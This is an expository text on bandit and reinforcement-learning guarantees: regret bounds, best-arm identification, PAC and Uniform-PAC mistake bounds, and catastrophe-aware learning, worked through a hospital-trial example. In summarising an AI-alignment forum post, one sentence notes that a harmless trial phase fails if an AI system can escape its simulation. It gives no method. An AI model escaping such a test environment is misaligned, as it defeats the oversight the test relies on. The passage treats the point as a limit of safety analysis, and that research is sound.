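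Making δ much smaller raises the regret bound relatively little. For rewards between 0 and 1 that need not come from fixed distributions, *Explore no more* (2015) gives a bound of 2√(2TK ln(K/δ)). With two arms and a million rounds, reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million only doubles the bound, from about 7,700 to about 15,200. The larger bound covers almost all of the runs that the smaller one left out.

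The algorithm must know δ in advance to achieve this, and the result covers only that value. *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (Gerchinovitz and Lattimore, 2016) shows how much worse regret can be without this knowledge. If an algorithm's expected regret has the best possible order, √(KT), then for small δ there are problems on which its regret reaches the order of √(KT) · ln(1/δ) with probability at least δ/2. The logarithm is now outside the square root, so the bound grows faster as δ shrinks.

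An algorithm with low expected regret can also have bad runs that are not rare. *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (2026) considers K arms, of which A are equally good and better than the rest. The expected regret can then be as low as about √T · (K − A)/K, which is a tenth of √T if nine arms out of ten are best. But for any algorithm that comes close to this average, there is a problem on which the regret reaches about √T with a probability of order (K − A)/K, or one run in ten in this example, ignoring constants.

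A high-probability bound may fail with probability up to δ, and it sets no limit on regret in the runs where it fails. An algorithm that played W throughout 5 per cent of its runs could therefore still satisfy a bound with δ = 0.05, although those runs alone would add 25,000 to its expected regret. The probability δ also applies to each run separately, so if a thousand hospitals each ran their own trial with δ = 0.05, the bound could fail in as many as 50 of them on average, with no guarantee about how many patients in each of those trials got W.

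## Simple regret and best-arm identification, which judge only the final choice

If only the final recommendation counts, the learner has no reason to avoid W during the trial phase. It even has a reason to keep trying W, because it needs results from both arms to compare them. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos point out in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* that with two arms, the best plan is essentially to give each arm half of the trials, regardless of what happens during them.

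### A fixed budget or a fixed confidence

Best-arm identification comes in two forms. The fixed-budget form sets the number of trials T in advance, and the learner tries to make its final answer as good as possible. The fixed-confidence form instead sets the permitted error probability δ, and the learner stops as soon as it can name the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) describes the fixed-budget form as a problem of allocating a resource and the fixed-confidence form as a problem of when to stop.

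Successive Rejects, which Audibert and colleagues designed, works with a fixed budget. It divides the trials of K arms into K − 1 phases. In each phase it tries all the remaining arms equally often, then drops the one with the lowest average. The last arm left is the recommendation. By the end of phase k, each remaining arm has had

(T − K) / (L · (K + 1 − k)) trials, where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

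and the algorithm rounds this number up. Suppose we add a third arm, M, that succeeds with probability 0.4, and allow 403 trials. Successive Rejects tries each arm 100 times, drops one, tries the other two 50 more times each, and recommends the better of them. Audibert and colleagues prove that

P( J is not the best arm ) ≤ K(K − 1)/2 · exp( −(T − K) / (L · H) )

where H is the largest value of i/Δ(i)², with the arms numbered from best to worst. Here H is 50, and the error probability is at most about 0.7 per cent. If the algorithm drops W first and M second, W has had 100 trials and M 150, for a regret of 80 that does not enter the score. W gets its 100 trials even if the first 50 all fail, because the algorithm fixes the length of each phase in advance.

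Successive Elimination works with a fixed confidence. As Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe it, the algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each arm and drops an arm when its interval lies entirely below that of another. For S and W, intervals that extend

w = √( ln(4n(n + 1)/δ) / (2n) )

on either side of the average after n trials of each arm are wide enough. By the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, the chance that either average ever strays outside its interval is then at most δ. The intervals separate once w falls below half the gap. With δ = 0.05 this typically takes about 110 trials of each arm, and with δ at one in a million about 207. Telling S from an arm that succeeds with probability 0.59 would take more than 600,000 trials of each.

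A fixed-confidence learner must be able to justify its answer from its own results. Simple regret carries no such requirement, so Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2022) call it "unverifiable" in *Revisiting Simple Regret*. The error bound for Successive Rejects, for example, depends on H, which in turn depends on the unknown gaps. After 403 trials, the hospital can't tell from the bound alone whether the answer is 99 per cent reliable or little better than a guess. Zhao and colleagues defend the weaker standard for cases such as biological experiments, where the budget is often too small to verify the answer to any useful degree.

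Theorists understand the fixed-confidence form better. *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (Goldberger, 2026) explains that an algorithm called Track-and-Stop needs the fewest possible trials on every problem, in the limit of very high confidence. The paper proves that with three or more arms, no fixed-budget algorithm can match the corresponding benchmark on every problem. That benchmark is the best fixed split of the trials, chosen by someone who already knows the means. The best split differs between problems, and a learner that doesn't know which problem it faces can't split the budget ideally for all of them. With three arms, every fixed-budget algorithm has some problem on which the exponent of its error probability is at most 88 per cent of the benchmark's.

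The loss may not be much larger than that. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn any fixed-confidence algorithm into a fixed-budget one that needs about as many trials, apart from logarithmic factors.

### Why low cumulative regret limits the final answer

A learner with low cumulative regret can always give a reasonably good final answer. If it recommends each arm i with probability N(i)/T, the fraction of rounds in which it played that arm, its expected simple regret is exactly E[Reg(T)]/T. But Bubeck and colleagues prove that a smaller cumulative regret also raises the lowest simple regret the learner can achieve.

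Suppose that, for every set of success-or-failure arms, a learner's expected cumulative regret is at most C · f(T), where the constant C may depend on the arms but the function f may not. Now take any three or more such arms with different success rates, all below 1. Then there are a constant D and an ordering of the arms for which

E[Δ(J)] ≥ (Δ_min / 2) · exp( −D · f(T) )

where Δ_min is the smallest gap between the best arm and another. The theorem covers every rule for choosing the final recommendation. It has to mention an ordering because a learner might always recommend the first arm on the list, which is a perfect answer whenever the best arm happens to be first.

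The proof uses runs in which the best and worst arms fail on every trial. With S, M and W, the learner's records in such a run are the same as if S and W always failed and M were the best arm. In that imagined problem, each trial of S or W would add 0.4 to the regret, so a learner that keeps its regret below C · f(T) on every problem would try each of them at most C · f(T)/0.4 times on average. In the real problem, a trial of S fails with probability 0.4 and a trial of W with probability 0.9, so the chance that so few trials all fail is at least exp(−D · f(T)) for some constant D.

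In such a run, the results don't distinguish S from W. If we swapped their places on the list, the learner would get the same records and recommend the same position on the list. In at least one of the two orders, it therefore fails to recommend S in at least half of these runs, and each such error gives a simple regret of at least Δ_min.

For UCB, f(T) is ln T, and exp(−D ln T) is a power of 1/T. Its simple regret can therefore fall only polynomially, with any final recommendation. Uniform exploration tries the arms in turn, so its cumulative regret grows in proportion to T and the theorem allows an exponential fall. Bubeck and colleagues show that it achieves one. If it recommends the arm with the highest average,

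E[Δ(J)] ≤ Σ Δ(i) · exp( −Δ(i)² · T/K ), summed over the worse arms

when T is a multiple of K. No learner can improve on an exponential fall, because cumulative regret never grows faster than T.

Some algorithms lie between the two. Audibert and colleagues study a version of UCB with the confidence width √(a/n), where the user chooses the constant a. The bound on its error probability falls exponentially in a, up to a limit that depends on the gaps, while the number of plays of a worse arm grows in proportion to a. Each further halving of the bound therefore requires giving W to roughly the same number of extra patients.

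### What a million rounds of uniform exploration buy

The theorem applies only with at least three arms, but the upper bounds also hold when S and W are the only arms. The table compares three learners that may use up to a million rounds. UCB1 recommends the arm it has played most, and its bound on simple regret comes from another theorem by Bubeck and colleagues.

| Learner | Trials of W | Expected missed cures during the trials | Upper bound on simple regret |
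|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform exploration | 500,000 | 250,000 | 0.5 · exp(−125,000) |
| UCB1 | about 110 | about 55 | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Successive Elimination, δ = one in a million | about 207, then stops | about 104 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Uniform exploration has by far the smallest simple regret, but the improvement has no practical value here. If all eight billion people alive later took the treatment that UCB1 recommends, the expected number of missed cures from a wrong recommendation would be below 0.1. Uniform exploration reduces that number to practically zero, but it causes about 250,000 missed cures during the trials. Bubeck and colleagues note that at large T simple regret is often too small for a computer to represent, and they advise reading their theorem only as a statement about the limit.

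Telling S from W doesn't take a million trials, but someone who sets a budget in advance doesn't know the gap and may choose a budget large enough to detect a small one. If the gap turns out to be large, a uniform design still keeps dividing trials equally between them until the budget is used up.

### Short trials and many arms

Avoiding bad arms can improve the final choice. Bubeck and colleagues distinguish three ranges of T, with boundaries that depend on the gaps. Uniform exploration gives the lowest simple regret only when T is large. At moderate T, UCB does better, especially with many arms. With 20 arms and 2,000 trials, uniform exploration tries each arm 100 times, including those that failed nearly every time at the start. UCB soon moves most of its trials to the leading arms, which are hard to tell apart.

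They also simulated two problems with 20 success-or-failure arms, repeating each 10,000 times. In both, UCB had lower simple regret than uniform exploration at moderate T, and uniform exploration did not overtake it at any T they plotted.

At small T the comparison is unclear, and they suggest relying on the worst-case bounds. These are of order √(K/T) for both methods, up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can achieve a better order. The best worst-case cumulative regret divided by T has the same order, so the two objectives hardly conflict in the worst case, but they do conflict when we fix a problem and let T grow.

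### Severe illness, cosmetics and the cases between

For Bubeck and colleagues, cumulative regret fits a trial on severely ill patients, and simple regret fits a test of a cosmetic cream. Many drug trials resemble both. The participants are ill, but far more patients may later receive whichever treatment wins. If N patients later get the recommended arm, the total expected loss is

E[Reg(T)] + N · E[Δ(J)]

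Cumulative regret alone is the right measure when N is zero, and simple regret dominates as N grows. But even a very large N justifies few trials of W. Suppose the hospital knows that the gap is 0.5 but not which treatment is better. Under the exponential bound for uniform exploration, the total loss is smallest with about 50 trials of each arm if a million patients follow, and with only about 77 if a billion follow. Uniform exploration reaches 500,000 trials of W because its objective gives the participants no weight.

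A hospital that doesn't know the gap can't choose the length of the trial so precisely. It could run an identification algorithm first and then give everyone the winning treatment. *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification* (2024) reports a proof that this plan doesn't achieve the optimal cumulative regret of Lai and Robbins whenever the identification algorithm is itself optimal. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) calls the goals of low regret and accurate inference "inherently misaligned", because better inference needs more exploration.

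Audibert and colleagues also apply the budget view to medicine. They agree that cumulative regret matters for a severe disease, but they list the patients in a clinical trial's test phase among the limited resources that a learner should use well. Each patient then uses up one unit of the budget, whether they get W or S.

In *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret* (2024), the learner must still name the best arm with a given confidence, but it aims to minimize its cumulative regret up to the moment it stops. The paper calls this measure "more ethically grounded and patient-centric" for clinical studies. Each trial of W adds 0.5 to the regret, and a trial of S adds nothing.

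The change makes a different split of patients between the arms attractive. Goldberger gives a formula which implies that, for two arms with normal rewards and equal variance, m patients on one arm and n on the other provide evidence in proportion to mn/(m + n). A hundred patients on each arm give a value of 50, and so do 550 on the better arm and 55 on the worse. The uneven split needs about three times as many patients in total but gives the worse treatment to only about half as many. The learner can't achieve the full reduction because it has to find out during the trial which arm should get the larger share.

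### Trials that harm nobody

Leaving the trial phase unscored is acceptable if trying a bad arm is no worse than trying a good one. Bubeck and colleagues started with Go programs such as MoGo, which choose a move by simulating how the game might continue after each candidate. A simulation takes the same computing time whether the move is good or bad, and a simulated defeat doesn't lose the real game. Audibert and colleagues add the example of a mobile phone that tests several channels just before a call, when a noisy channel doesn't disturb anyone yet.

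Other trials need some way to protect the people they could harm. Someone has to wear the cream, so the company relies on the harm staying small and on the test reaching only a few people. A learner meant to find a safe arm may depend on such protection too. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) proposes a learner that must recommend an arm that is safe up to a tolerance, but may try unsafe arms while it searches.

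If the barrier can fail, the number of harmful trials matters again. Suppose each trial of a harmful arm has one chance in 100,000 of causing harm outside the test. Over a million rounds, uniform exploration with 500,000 such trials would cause harm five times on average, while a learner with 110 would cause it about 0.001 times. Both could have the same simple regret. The premise therefore holds only if the expected harm is small, which depends on the number of harmful trials, the chance of failure in each, and the harm a failure would do.

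A simulation avoids the danger but may rank the arms wrongly. If each simulated mean can differ from the true one by up to 0.05, the arm that looks best in the simulation may be worse than the true best arm by as much as 0.1. More simulated trials can't correct this, because they only make the estimates of the simulated means more accurate. The hospital would have to compare the simulation with results from real patients, including patients who got W if it wants to check the predicted effect of W.

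## PAC mistake bounds and what ε and δ leave out

With probability at least 1 − δ, a PAC mistake bound limits the number of rounds that fall short of the best possible by more than ε. Unlike a bound on simple regret, it covers the rounds in which the learner is still learning.

Kakade introduced this count for reinforcement learning in 2003. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, compare it with two older models. In Valiant's original PAC model of 1984, a learner makes all its mistakes during a training phase and must then give a good answer. In Littlestone's mistake-bound model of 1988, the learner makes a series of predictions, and every wrong one counts. The reinforcement learning version takes its high-probability guarantee from Valiant's model and its count of mistakes over the whole run from Littlestone's. Strehl and colleagues point out that their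 definition does not limit when the algorithm acts poorly, or how poorly.

### Regret as an area, PAC as a count

Dann and colleagues compare the guarantees through the errors Δ₁, Δ₂, …, which are the shortfalls in successive episodes. Cumulative regret is the sum of the first T errors, which they describe as an integral. Expected regret is the average of this sum over all runs, and a high-probability regret bound is a quantile of it, a value that the sum exceeds in at most a fraction δ of runs.

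A PAC mistake bound limits the number of rounds in which a learner's regret exceeds ε, and this limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It does not measure the total regret across rounds.

### Small errors in every episode

An (ε, δ)-PAC algorithm may therefore be ε/2-suboptimal in every episode. With ε = 0.02, a learner that always chooses a treatment with a success rate of 0.59 instead of S makes no mistakes, but it misses an average of 10,000 cures per million patients. Dann and colleagues note that many PAC algorithms do behave like this, because they are designed to stop learning once they find a policy within ε of the best. Since the shortfall is an average, it can also stay below ε when a policy causes rare but severe harm.

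A smaller ε tightens this allowance but permits more large errors. Suppose a PAC bound permits 1/ε² mistakes and the largest possible shortfall is 1. In the worst case that Dann and colleagues construct, the learner makes the worst possible choice in each of the first 1/ε² rounds and falls short by ε in every later round. With ε = 0.01 and a million rounds, the shortfalls add up to 10,000 over the first 10,000 rounds and 9,900 over the remaining 990,000, for a total of 19,900. The best choice of ε for this horizon lowers the total only to about 18,800, whereas the regret bound for two arms was about 1,414.

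In general, a mistake bound of order 1/ε² guarantees regret of order T^(2/3) at best, and only if ε is chosen to suit the horizon T. For any fixed ε, the bound allows regret to grow in proportion to T. *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) adds that an algorithm tailored to one ε performs poorly when evaluated at a smaller ε.

### How many large errors a finite bound permits

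The permitted number of larger errors is finite but can be enormous. Strehl and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, in which each action can change the state the learner faces next. For an optimistic algorithm called R-MAX, they prove a mistake bound of order

S²A / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁶)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 200 billion steps if we ignore constants. Their lower bound for any algorithm, of order (SA/ε²) · ln(S/δ), is only about 10,000 steps for δ = 0.05, and they warn that worst-case bounds can be too pessimistic in practice.

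The pessimism can still affect practice when an algorithm takes its settings from the bound. Dann and colleagues simulated 10 million episodes on randomly generated problems, some with only five states. Three of the PAC algorithms they tested collect a fixed amount of data before changing their policy. With the amounts the theory required, none would have changed its policy during the simulation. Dann and colleagues had to reduce the amounts by a factor of 1,000 for two of the algorithms and a million for the third, which voided the algorithms' guarantees.

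Only the reward range and the discount factor limit how bad each of these errors can be. Strehl and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 a shortfall can be up to 10.

### Why the count conflicts with expected regret

An algorithm with sublinear expected regret cannot have a finite PAC bound for small ε, even if it only has to handle two-armed bandits with success-or-failure rewards. Dann and colleagues prove this by comparing two problems that differ only in the second arm. The success rates below are example values.

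| | First arm | Second arm |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Problem B | 0.55 | 0.60 |

In problem A the second arm is worse by 0.05. If an algorithm has a PAC bound for some ε below 0.05, there must be a number N such that it plays the second arm at most N times with some probability β > 0.

Results from the first arm are equally likely in both problems. A failure of the second arm is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as likely in B as in A, and a success is 1.2 times as likely. So any run with at most N plays of the second arm is at least 0.8^N times as likely in B, and

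P( at most N plays of the second arm in B ) ≥ 0.8^N · β

In these runs the algorithm plays the first arm, which is now the worse one, in all but N rounds. Its expected regret in B is therefore at least

0.05 · 0.8^N · β · (T − N)

which grows in proportion to T. The only way to avoid this is to play the second arm infinitely often in A with probability 1, and then the number of mistakes in A has no limit.

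The factor 0.8^N is tiny for large N because it allows for the case in which every trial fails. More typical results are much less conclusive. For example, 50 successes and 50 failures of the second arm are 0.13 times as likely in B as in A, so a learner that gives up the arm after such results will quite often do so when it is the better one.

The inequality also implies that δ cannot be zero. Any algorithm that reliably stops making mistakes in A has some chance of permanently abandoning the better arm in B, after which it makes a mistake in almost every round. UCB1 avoids that outcome because it never stops giving some patients the worse treatment. A learner with a PAC mistake bound can spare later patients this exploration, but in a small fraction of runs it may settle on the wrong treatment.

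### Counting errors at every tolerance

Uniform-PAC limits the number of bars above every height at once, which also limits their total area. If the largest possible shortfall is 1,

Reg(T) ≤ ∫ min(T, N_ε) dε, for ε from 0 to 1

With at most C/ε² errors at each level ε, the integral is less than 2√(CT). For C = 1 and a million rounds, that is 2,000, about a ninth of the figure from the single-ε bound. Dann and colleagues also show that, under such a bound, the shortfall tends to zero with probability at least 1 − δ. A Uniform-PAC algorithm still cannot achieve sublinear expected regret, because it also has a PAC bound for each ε.

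Their algorithm UBEV meets the standard. For small ε, its number of errors is of order SAH⁴/ε² apart from logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in an episode. Like UCB1 it acts on optimistic estimates, but its confidence width depends only on the number of trials n and not on the round number. For a two-armed bandit and δ = 0.01 the width is

w = √( (2 ln ln n + 8.2) / n )

for n of 3 or more. Unlike under UCB1, W's index stays the same while the learner plays S. As with UCB1, the learner can choose W only while the gap of 0.5 is at most 2w, which rules out further plays after about 184. In at least 99 per cent of runs, no more than about 184 patients ever get W, however long the run. If W's average is close to its true mean of 0.1, about 43 plays are enough to bring its index below 0.6.

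The intervals have to hold after every number of trials, which gives them infinitely many chances to fail. One simple solution is to allow the nth interval a failure probability proportional to δ/n². These probabilities have a finite sum, and the resulting width, of order √(ln n / n), suffices for Uniform-PAC. Bounds based on the law of the iterated logarithm are narrower. An average changes little while the number of trials doubles from n to 2n, so the proof can allow for failure once per doubling instead of once per trial. There are about log₂ n doublings up to n, so ln ln n replaces ln n in the width. At a million trials, ln n is 13.8 and ln ln n is 2.6. No intervals that must hold after every number of trials can shrink at a faster rate.

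### Larger problems

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of results since 2018, describes the theory as essentially settled for problems small enough to list every state. Learning a policy within ε of the best takes about SAH³/ε² episodes, and no algorithm can improve on that by more than logarithmic factors. For 10 states, 2 actions, 5 steps and ε = 0.1, that is 250,000 episodes, ignoring constant factors.

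Steier recommends PAC guarantees for settings where mistakes have serious consequences, such as a clinical trial that must not assign a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes. But the survey's basic PAC definition applies only to the policy the learner delivers at the end. Like best-arm identification, it does not measure what happens to patients in the 250,000 episodes before that. The survey's definition of Uniform-PAC does count bad episodes during learning.

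For problems with too many states to list, *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) gives bounds that depend on the number of features describing a state and action. *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (Wu, He and Gu, 2023) extends such bounds to some nonlinear models, and the count is still of order 1/ε². In *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026), the count covers only shortfalls larger than ε plus a fixed floor, so errors below the floor may again continue for ever.

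Steier's list of open problems includes Uniform-PAC guarantees for more flexible models under conditions that a user can check from data. The survey's framework does not cover learning under safety constraints.

### Finite does not mean early or none

Uniform-PAC limits the number of severe errors but does not prevent them. Even if one treatment always worked and the other never did, UBEV with δ = 0.01 could give the useless treatment to as many as ten patients before that treatment's index fell below 1.

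A Uniform-PAC learner can still make an error very late. We can take any such learner and make it choose an arm at random in round one billion. This adds at most one error at each tolerance, so the learner is still Uniform-PAC, with a bound larger by one. Patient one billion then has an even chance of getting W, although the results have favoured S for a very long time.

The hospital also can't tell when the permitted errors have run out. Dann, Li and colleagues (2018) point out that a learner observes its rewards but not its shortfalls. A hospital can count how many patients got each treatment, but not which of those choices were mistakes. *Policy Certificates* proposes that the algorithm output an upper limit on its shortfall before each episode, so that people can intervene.

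### One per cent across a thousand hospitals

Like a high-probability regret bound, a PAC bound may fail in a fraction δ of runs, and it sets no limit on what happens in them. One algorithm in Dann and colleagues' proofs follows the worst possible policy throughout those runs and still satisfies its PAC bound.

If 1,000 hospitals each run an independent learner with δ = 0.01, and each guarantee fails with the maximum allowed probability, about ten hospitals will have no valid limit on how many patients get W. No hospital would know whether it was one of the ten. The chance that all 1,000 guarantees hold is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. With a million patients per hospital, the other 990 hospitals would give W to at most about 182,000 patients in total, while the ten could give it to as many as ten million.

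Someone responsible for all 1,000 hospitals might want at most a 1 per cent chance that any promise fails. Setting δ to 0.00001 at each hospital achieves this, even if the hospitals' results depend on one another. UBEV's limit on the number of patients who get W then rises from about 184 to about 297 per hospital. A more typical number of patients on W rises from 43 to 72 per hospital, or about 29,000 more across all the hospitals. The increase is this small because the width depends on δ only through a logarithm.

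The real risk may be far below δ. For UBEV to abandon S in favour of W, the index of S would have to fall below about 0.1, which could happen only after at least 1,200 trials of S in which fewer than 10 per cent succeeded. That is practically impossible for a treatment that cures 60 per cent of patients. But this calculation uses the true success rates, which the hospitals don't know. From the guarantee alone, they can conclude only that the risk is at most 1 per cent.

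That figure also accounts only for chance variation in the results. If a treatment can do more harm than the assumed range of rewards allows, the confidence intervals may be wrong at all 1,000 hospitals at once.

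## Bounded losses and actions that are rarely but severely harmful

The guarantees for UCB1, UBEV and Successive Elimination all depend on a known range of rewards, usually from 0 to 1. The range enters their proofs through Hoeffding's lemma. If a result X always lies between a and b and has mean μ, then for every number λ

E[ exp(λ(X − μ)) ] ≤ exp( λ²(b − a)²/8 )

For the average of n independent results to exceed μ by w, the sum of their deviations has to reach nw. By Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most exp(nλ²(b − a)²/8 − λnw) for any positive λ. Choosing λ = 4w/(b − a)² makes this limit as small as possible and gives

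P( average − μ ≥ w ) ≤ exp( −2nw²/(b − a)² )

With a range of 1, this is the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound behind UCB1's confidence width. A range ten times as large requires a width ten times as large, and the learner then needs a hundred times as many trials to reach the same accuracy. For arm R, whose rewards range from −10,000 to 0.7, it needs about a hundred million times as many trials as it would with a range of 1.

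### Rescaling a catastrophe

The assumption looks harmless because we can rescale any bounded reward to lie between 0 and 1. To include R's disasters, we add 10,000 to every reward and divide by 10,001.

| Result | Original reward | Rescaled reward |
|---|---|---|
| S or W cures the patient | 1 | 1 |
| R has its usual effect | 0.7 | 0.99997 |
| S or W fails | 0 | 0.99990 |
| R causes a disaster | −10,000 | 0 |

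A cure and a failure now differ by only one part in 10,000. The gap between S and W shrinks from 0.5 to 0.00005, and the gap between S and R from 0.90 to 0.00009. UCB1's theorem applies again, but its limit on plays of W in a million rounds rises from 446 to about 44 billion. For three arms, the worst-case bound of order √(KT) is about 17 million in the original units, although always choosing R would give a regret of only 900,000.

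The algorithm also performs worse. After about 330,000 trials, an arm's confidence width is still about 0.009, a hundred times the largest gap. UCB1 would therefore give each treatment to about 330,000 patients, and R would cause about 33 disasters.

UCB1 run on the original rewards would do better in this example, because it would favour R only until the first disaster. A disaster within the first 100,000 trials would pull R's average below 0.6, and UCB1 would then almost always avoid R for the rest of the million rounds. But if R's disasters happened only once in a million trials on average, its mean would be 0.69 and it would be better than S. In about one run in ten, a disaster would still occur within the first 100,000 trials, and UCB1 would usually drop the better treatment for good.

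Rescaling also requires knowing the worst possible result, which a hospital testing a new drug may not know. In *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits*, Hadiji and Stoltz (2020) prove that a learner that doesn't know the range, even if it is finite, can't have both regret of order ln T on each fixed problem and worst-case regret of order √T. If its worst-case regret is of order √T, its bounds on fixed problems must also be at least of order √T.

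### How many trials of R are enough

After 1,000 trials of R, the chance that no disaster has happened is 0.9999^1000, or about 90 per cent. If none has, R's average is exactly 0.7. If S has also had 1,000 trials, its average is probably close to 0.6, and R looks better by more than six standard errors.

Suppose the hospital wants to know R's mean to within 0.45, half of its gap to S, with 95 per cent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality requires

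n = (b − a)² · ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 0.45²)

trials. For R this is about 900 million, in which about 90,000 disasters would happen.

This number is so large because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range. A range of 10,000 allows a variance of up to 25 million, but R's variance is about 10,000, because its disasters are rare. Bernstein's inequality takes the variance σ² into account. If no result differs from the mean by more than M, it requires

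n = 2(σ² + 0.45 · M/3) · ln(2/0.05) / 0.45²

trials. That is about 420,000 for R, with about 42 disasters. But the hospital would have to know the variance in advance. After 1,000 clean trials, the observed variance is zero, which is why versions of the inequality that estimate the variance from the data still include a term proportional to the range.

A more modest aim is to show only that disasters are rare. If the true rate is r, the chance of n trials without a disaster is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent when n reaches about 3/r, a result known as the rule of three. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a disaster. Since R's rate is 1 in 10,000, only about one hospital in twenty would complete that many trials without one.

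Even this would not justify using R. One disaster does as much harm as 10,000 cures do good, so R is better than S only if its disaster rate is below about 1 in 100,000. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 300,000 trials without a disaster.

A learner that knew both possible results of R but not the disaster rate would still face the Lai–Robbins lower bound. It must distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from one just below 1 in 100,000, and each trial provides only about 0.00014 units of evidence on average. For a million rounds, the leading term of the bound is about 98,500 plays of R, which would include about ten disasters. UCB1 on the original rewards has only one disaster because it is not consistent.

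### Heavy tails and finite means

Some bandit algorithms don't need bounded rewards. *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) extends UCB to rewards X for which the mean of |X| to the power 1 + ε is finite, for some ε between 0 and 1, so the variance may be infinite.

These algorithms replace the ordinary average with an estimate that a few extreme results can't distort. One such estimate, the median of means, splits the trials into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. For R, a group of m trials contains no disaster with probability about exp(−m/10,000). If the groups have fewer than about 6,900 trials, more than half of them will typically contain none, and the estimate will be 0.7, which leaves out the rare disasters that cause nearly all of R's harm.

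The guarantees remain valid because the confidence intervals allow for this error. *Fast UCB-type algorithms for stochastic bandits* (2024) gives the width of these intervals, which grows with an assumed bound v on the moment. If v matches R's variance of about 10,000, the learner needs roughly as many trials as under Bernstein's inequality. But the learner can't estimate v from a record with no disasters, because 1,000 results of 0.7 are compatible with almost any value of v. *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2024) doesn't need such a bound, but it assumes that rewards are symmetric around their mean. R doesn't meet this assumption because it has no gains as large as its disastrous losses.

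Even a perfect estimate of the mean would not protect the first trial. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that a learner can explore without regard to risk whenever the expected reward of every action is bounded. One trial of R adds less to the expected regret than two trials of W. Under regret theory, the learner can therefore try R and make up for the average loss later, even if it could not make up for a disaster.

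### Looking where disasters are likely

If disasters can happen safely in a test, the learner can look for them where they are most likely. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post on bandit learning with catastrophes, develops an idea of the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor. The learner chooses among K experts, each of which is a fixed rule for acting on an input such as a patient's records. During a trial phase catastrophes do no harm, because they happen in a simulation or because human overseers only evaluate the proposed actions. The learner then recommends one expert for real use. The payoff of expert i on input x is

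reward(x, i) − risk(x, i)/τ

where the reward is at most b, the risk measures the danger of a catastrophe, and τ is the risk tolerance. A catastrophe therefore costs 1/τ. With a standard PAC algorithm called Median Elimination, the number of trials is of order

K · (b + 1/τ)² · ln(1/δ) / ε²

If a catastrophe costs 10,000, as it does for R, the squared term is again about a hundred million.

The post proposes sampling inputs from a guess about which inputs are dangerous. For each expert, the true risk distribution q is the distribution of inputs given that a catastrophe happens. The learner doesn't know q but has a guess q̂ with a "grain of truth", meaning that for some known constant a, q̂(x) is at least q(x)/a for every input x. The learner multiplies each observed risk by p(x)/q̂(x), where p is the distribution of inputs in real use, to correct for oversampling dangerous inputs.

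Suppose all of R's disasters happen to patients with a genetic trait that one patient in 10,000 has. If the guess makes these patients 1 per cent of the sample, a is 100. Simulated disasters occur once in 100 trials instead of once in 10,000, and the correction counts each as a loss of 100 instead of 10,000. The average loss per trial is 1 either way, but the range of losses is much smaller.

The learner also caps each corrected penalty at a(b + ε). The post assumes that some expert never risks a catastrophe, so an expert with an average penalty above b + ε is more than ε worse than the safe one and can't be a good choice. For an expert with a smaller average penalty, the grain of truth ensures that no corrected penalty exceeds the cap. The required number of trials falls to order

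K · (b + a(b + ε))² · ln(1/δ) / ε²

which no longer contains τ. With b = 1, ε = 0.1 and a = 100, the learner needs about 8,000 times fewer trials than before.

A commenter objected that a simpler algorithm would lead to a similar conclusion by repeatedly testing an arm on inputs from the guess to verify that it causes no catastrophe. The commenter also suspected that the cost should grow with a, not with its square. According to the reply, the square is almost certainly unnecessary, and the more complicated method is a way to trade a small risk of catastrophe against reward, but simple testing is enough if the tolerated risk is zero.

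The post itself raises more serious doubts. Finding a guess with a grain of truth for every expert and every input may be very hard. If the guess leaves out the genetic trait altogether, no finite a exists and the guarantee no longer holds. The learner also has to know how often each input will occur in real use, and the trial phase has to be harmless, a condition that fails if an AI system can escape from its simulation. Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes*, on which the post builds, notes that learners typically can't avoid catastrophes reliably without strong statistical assumptions.

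The approach extends to inputs that an adversary chooses. In each round, the learner explores with a chosen probability and otherwise acts for real. Exploring reveals the reward and the risk but earns nothing, while acting earns the payoff without revealing it. Suppose some arm is always safe, and the learner has estimates of how often to check each arm that are never too low and whose total is too high by at most a constant factor. Then both the regret and the number of exploration rounds can stay at order T^(5/6) over T rounds, however severe a catastrophe is. For a million rounds, T^(5/6) is 100,000. The assumption that some arm is always safe may not hold for a car in traffic.

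### Estimating rare failures of language models

Testing a language model can be nearly harmless, since a developer can sample a dangerous answer without anyone acting on it. But it takes a very large number of trials to show that failures are rare enough. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), some models made no errors on some types of maths problem in an evaluation with a million samples. The upper limit on their failure rate was still 5.3 in a million, which would allow 5,300 failures a day at a billion daily queries.

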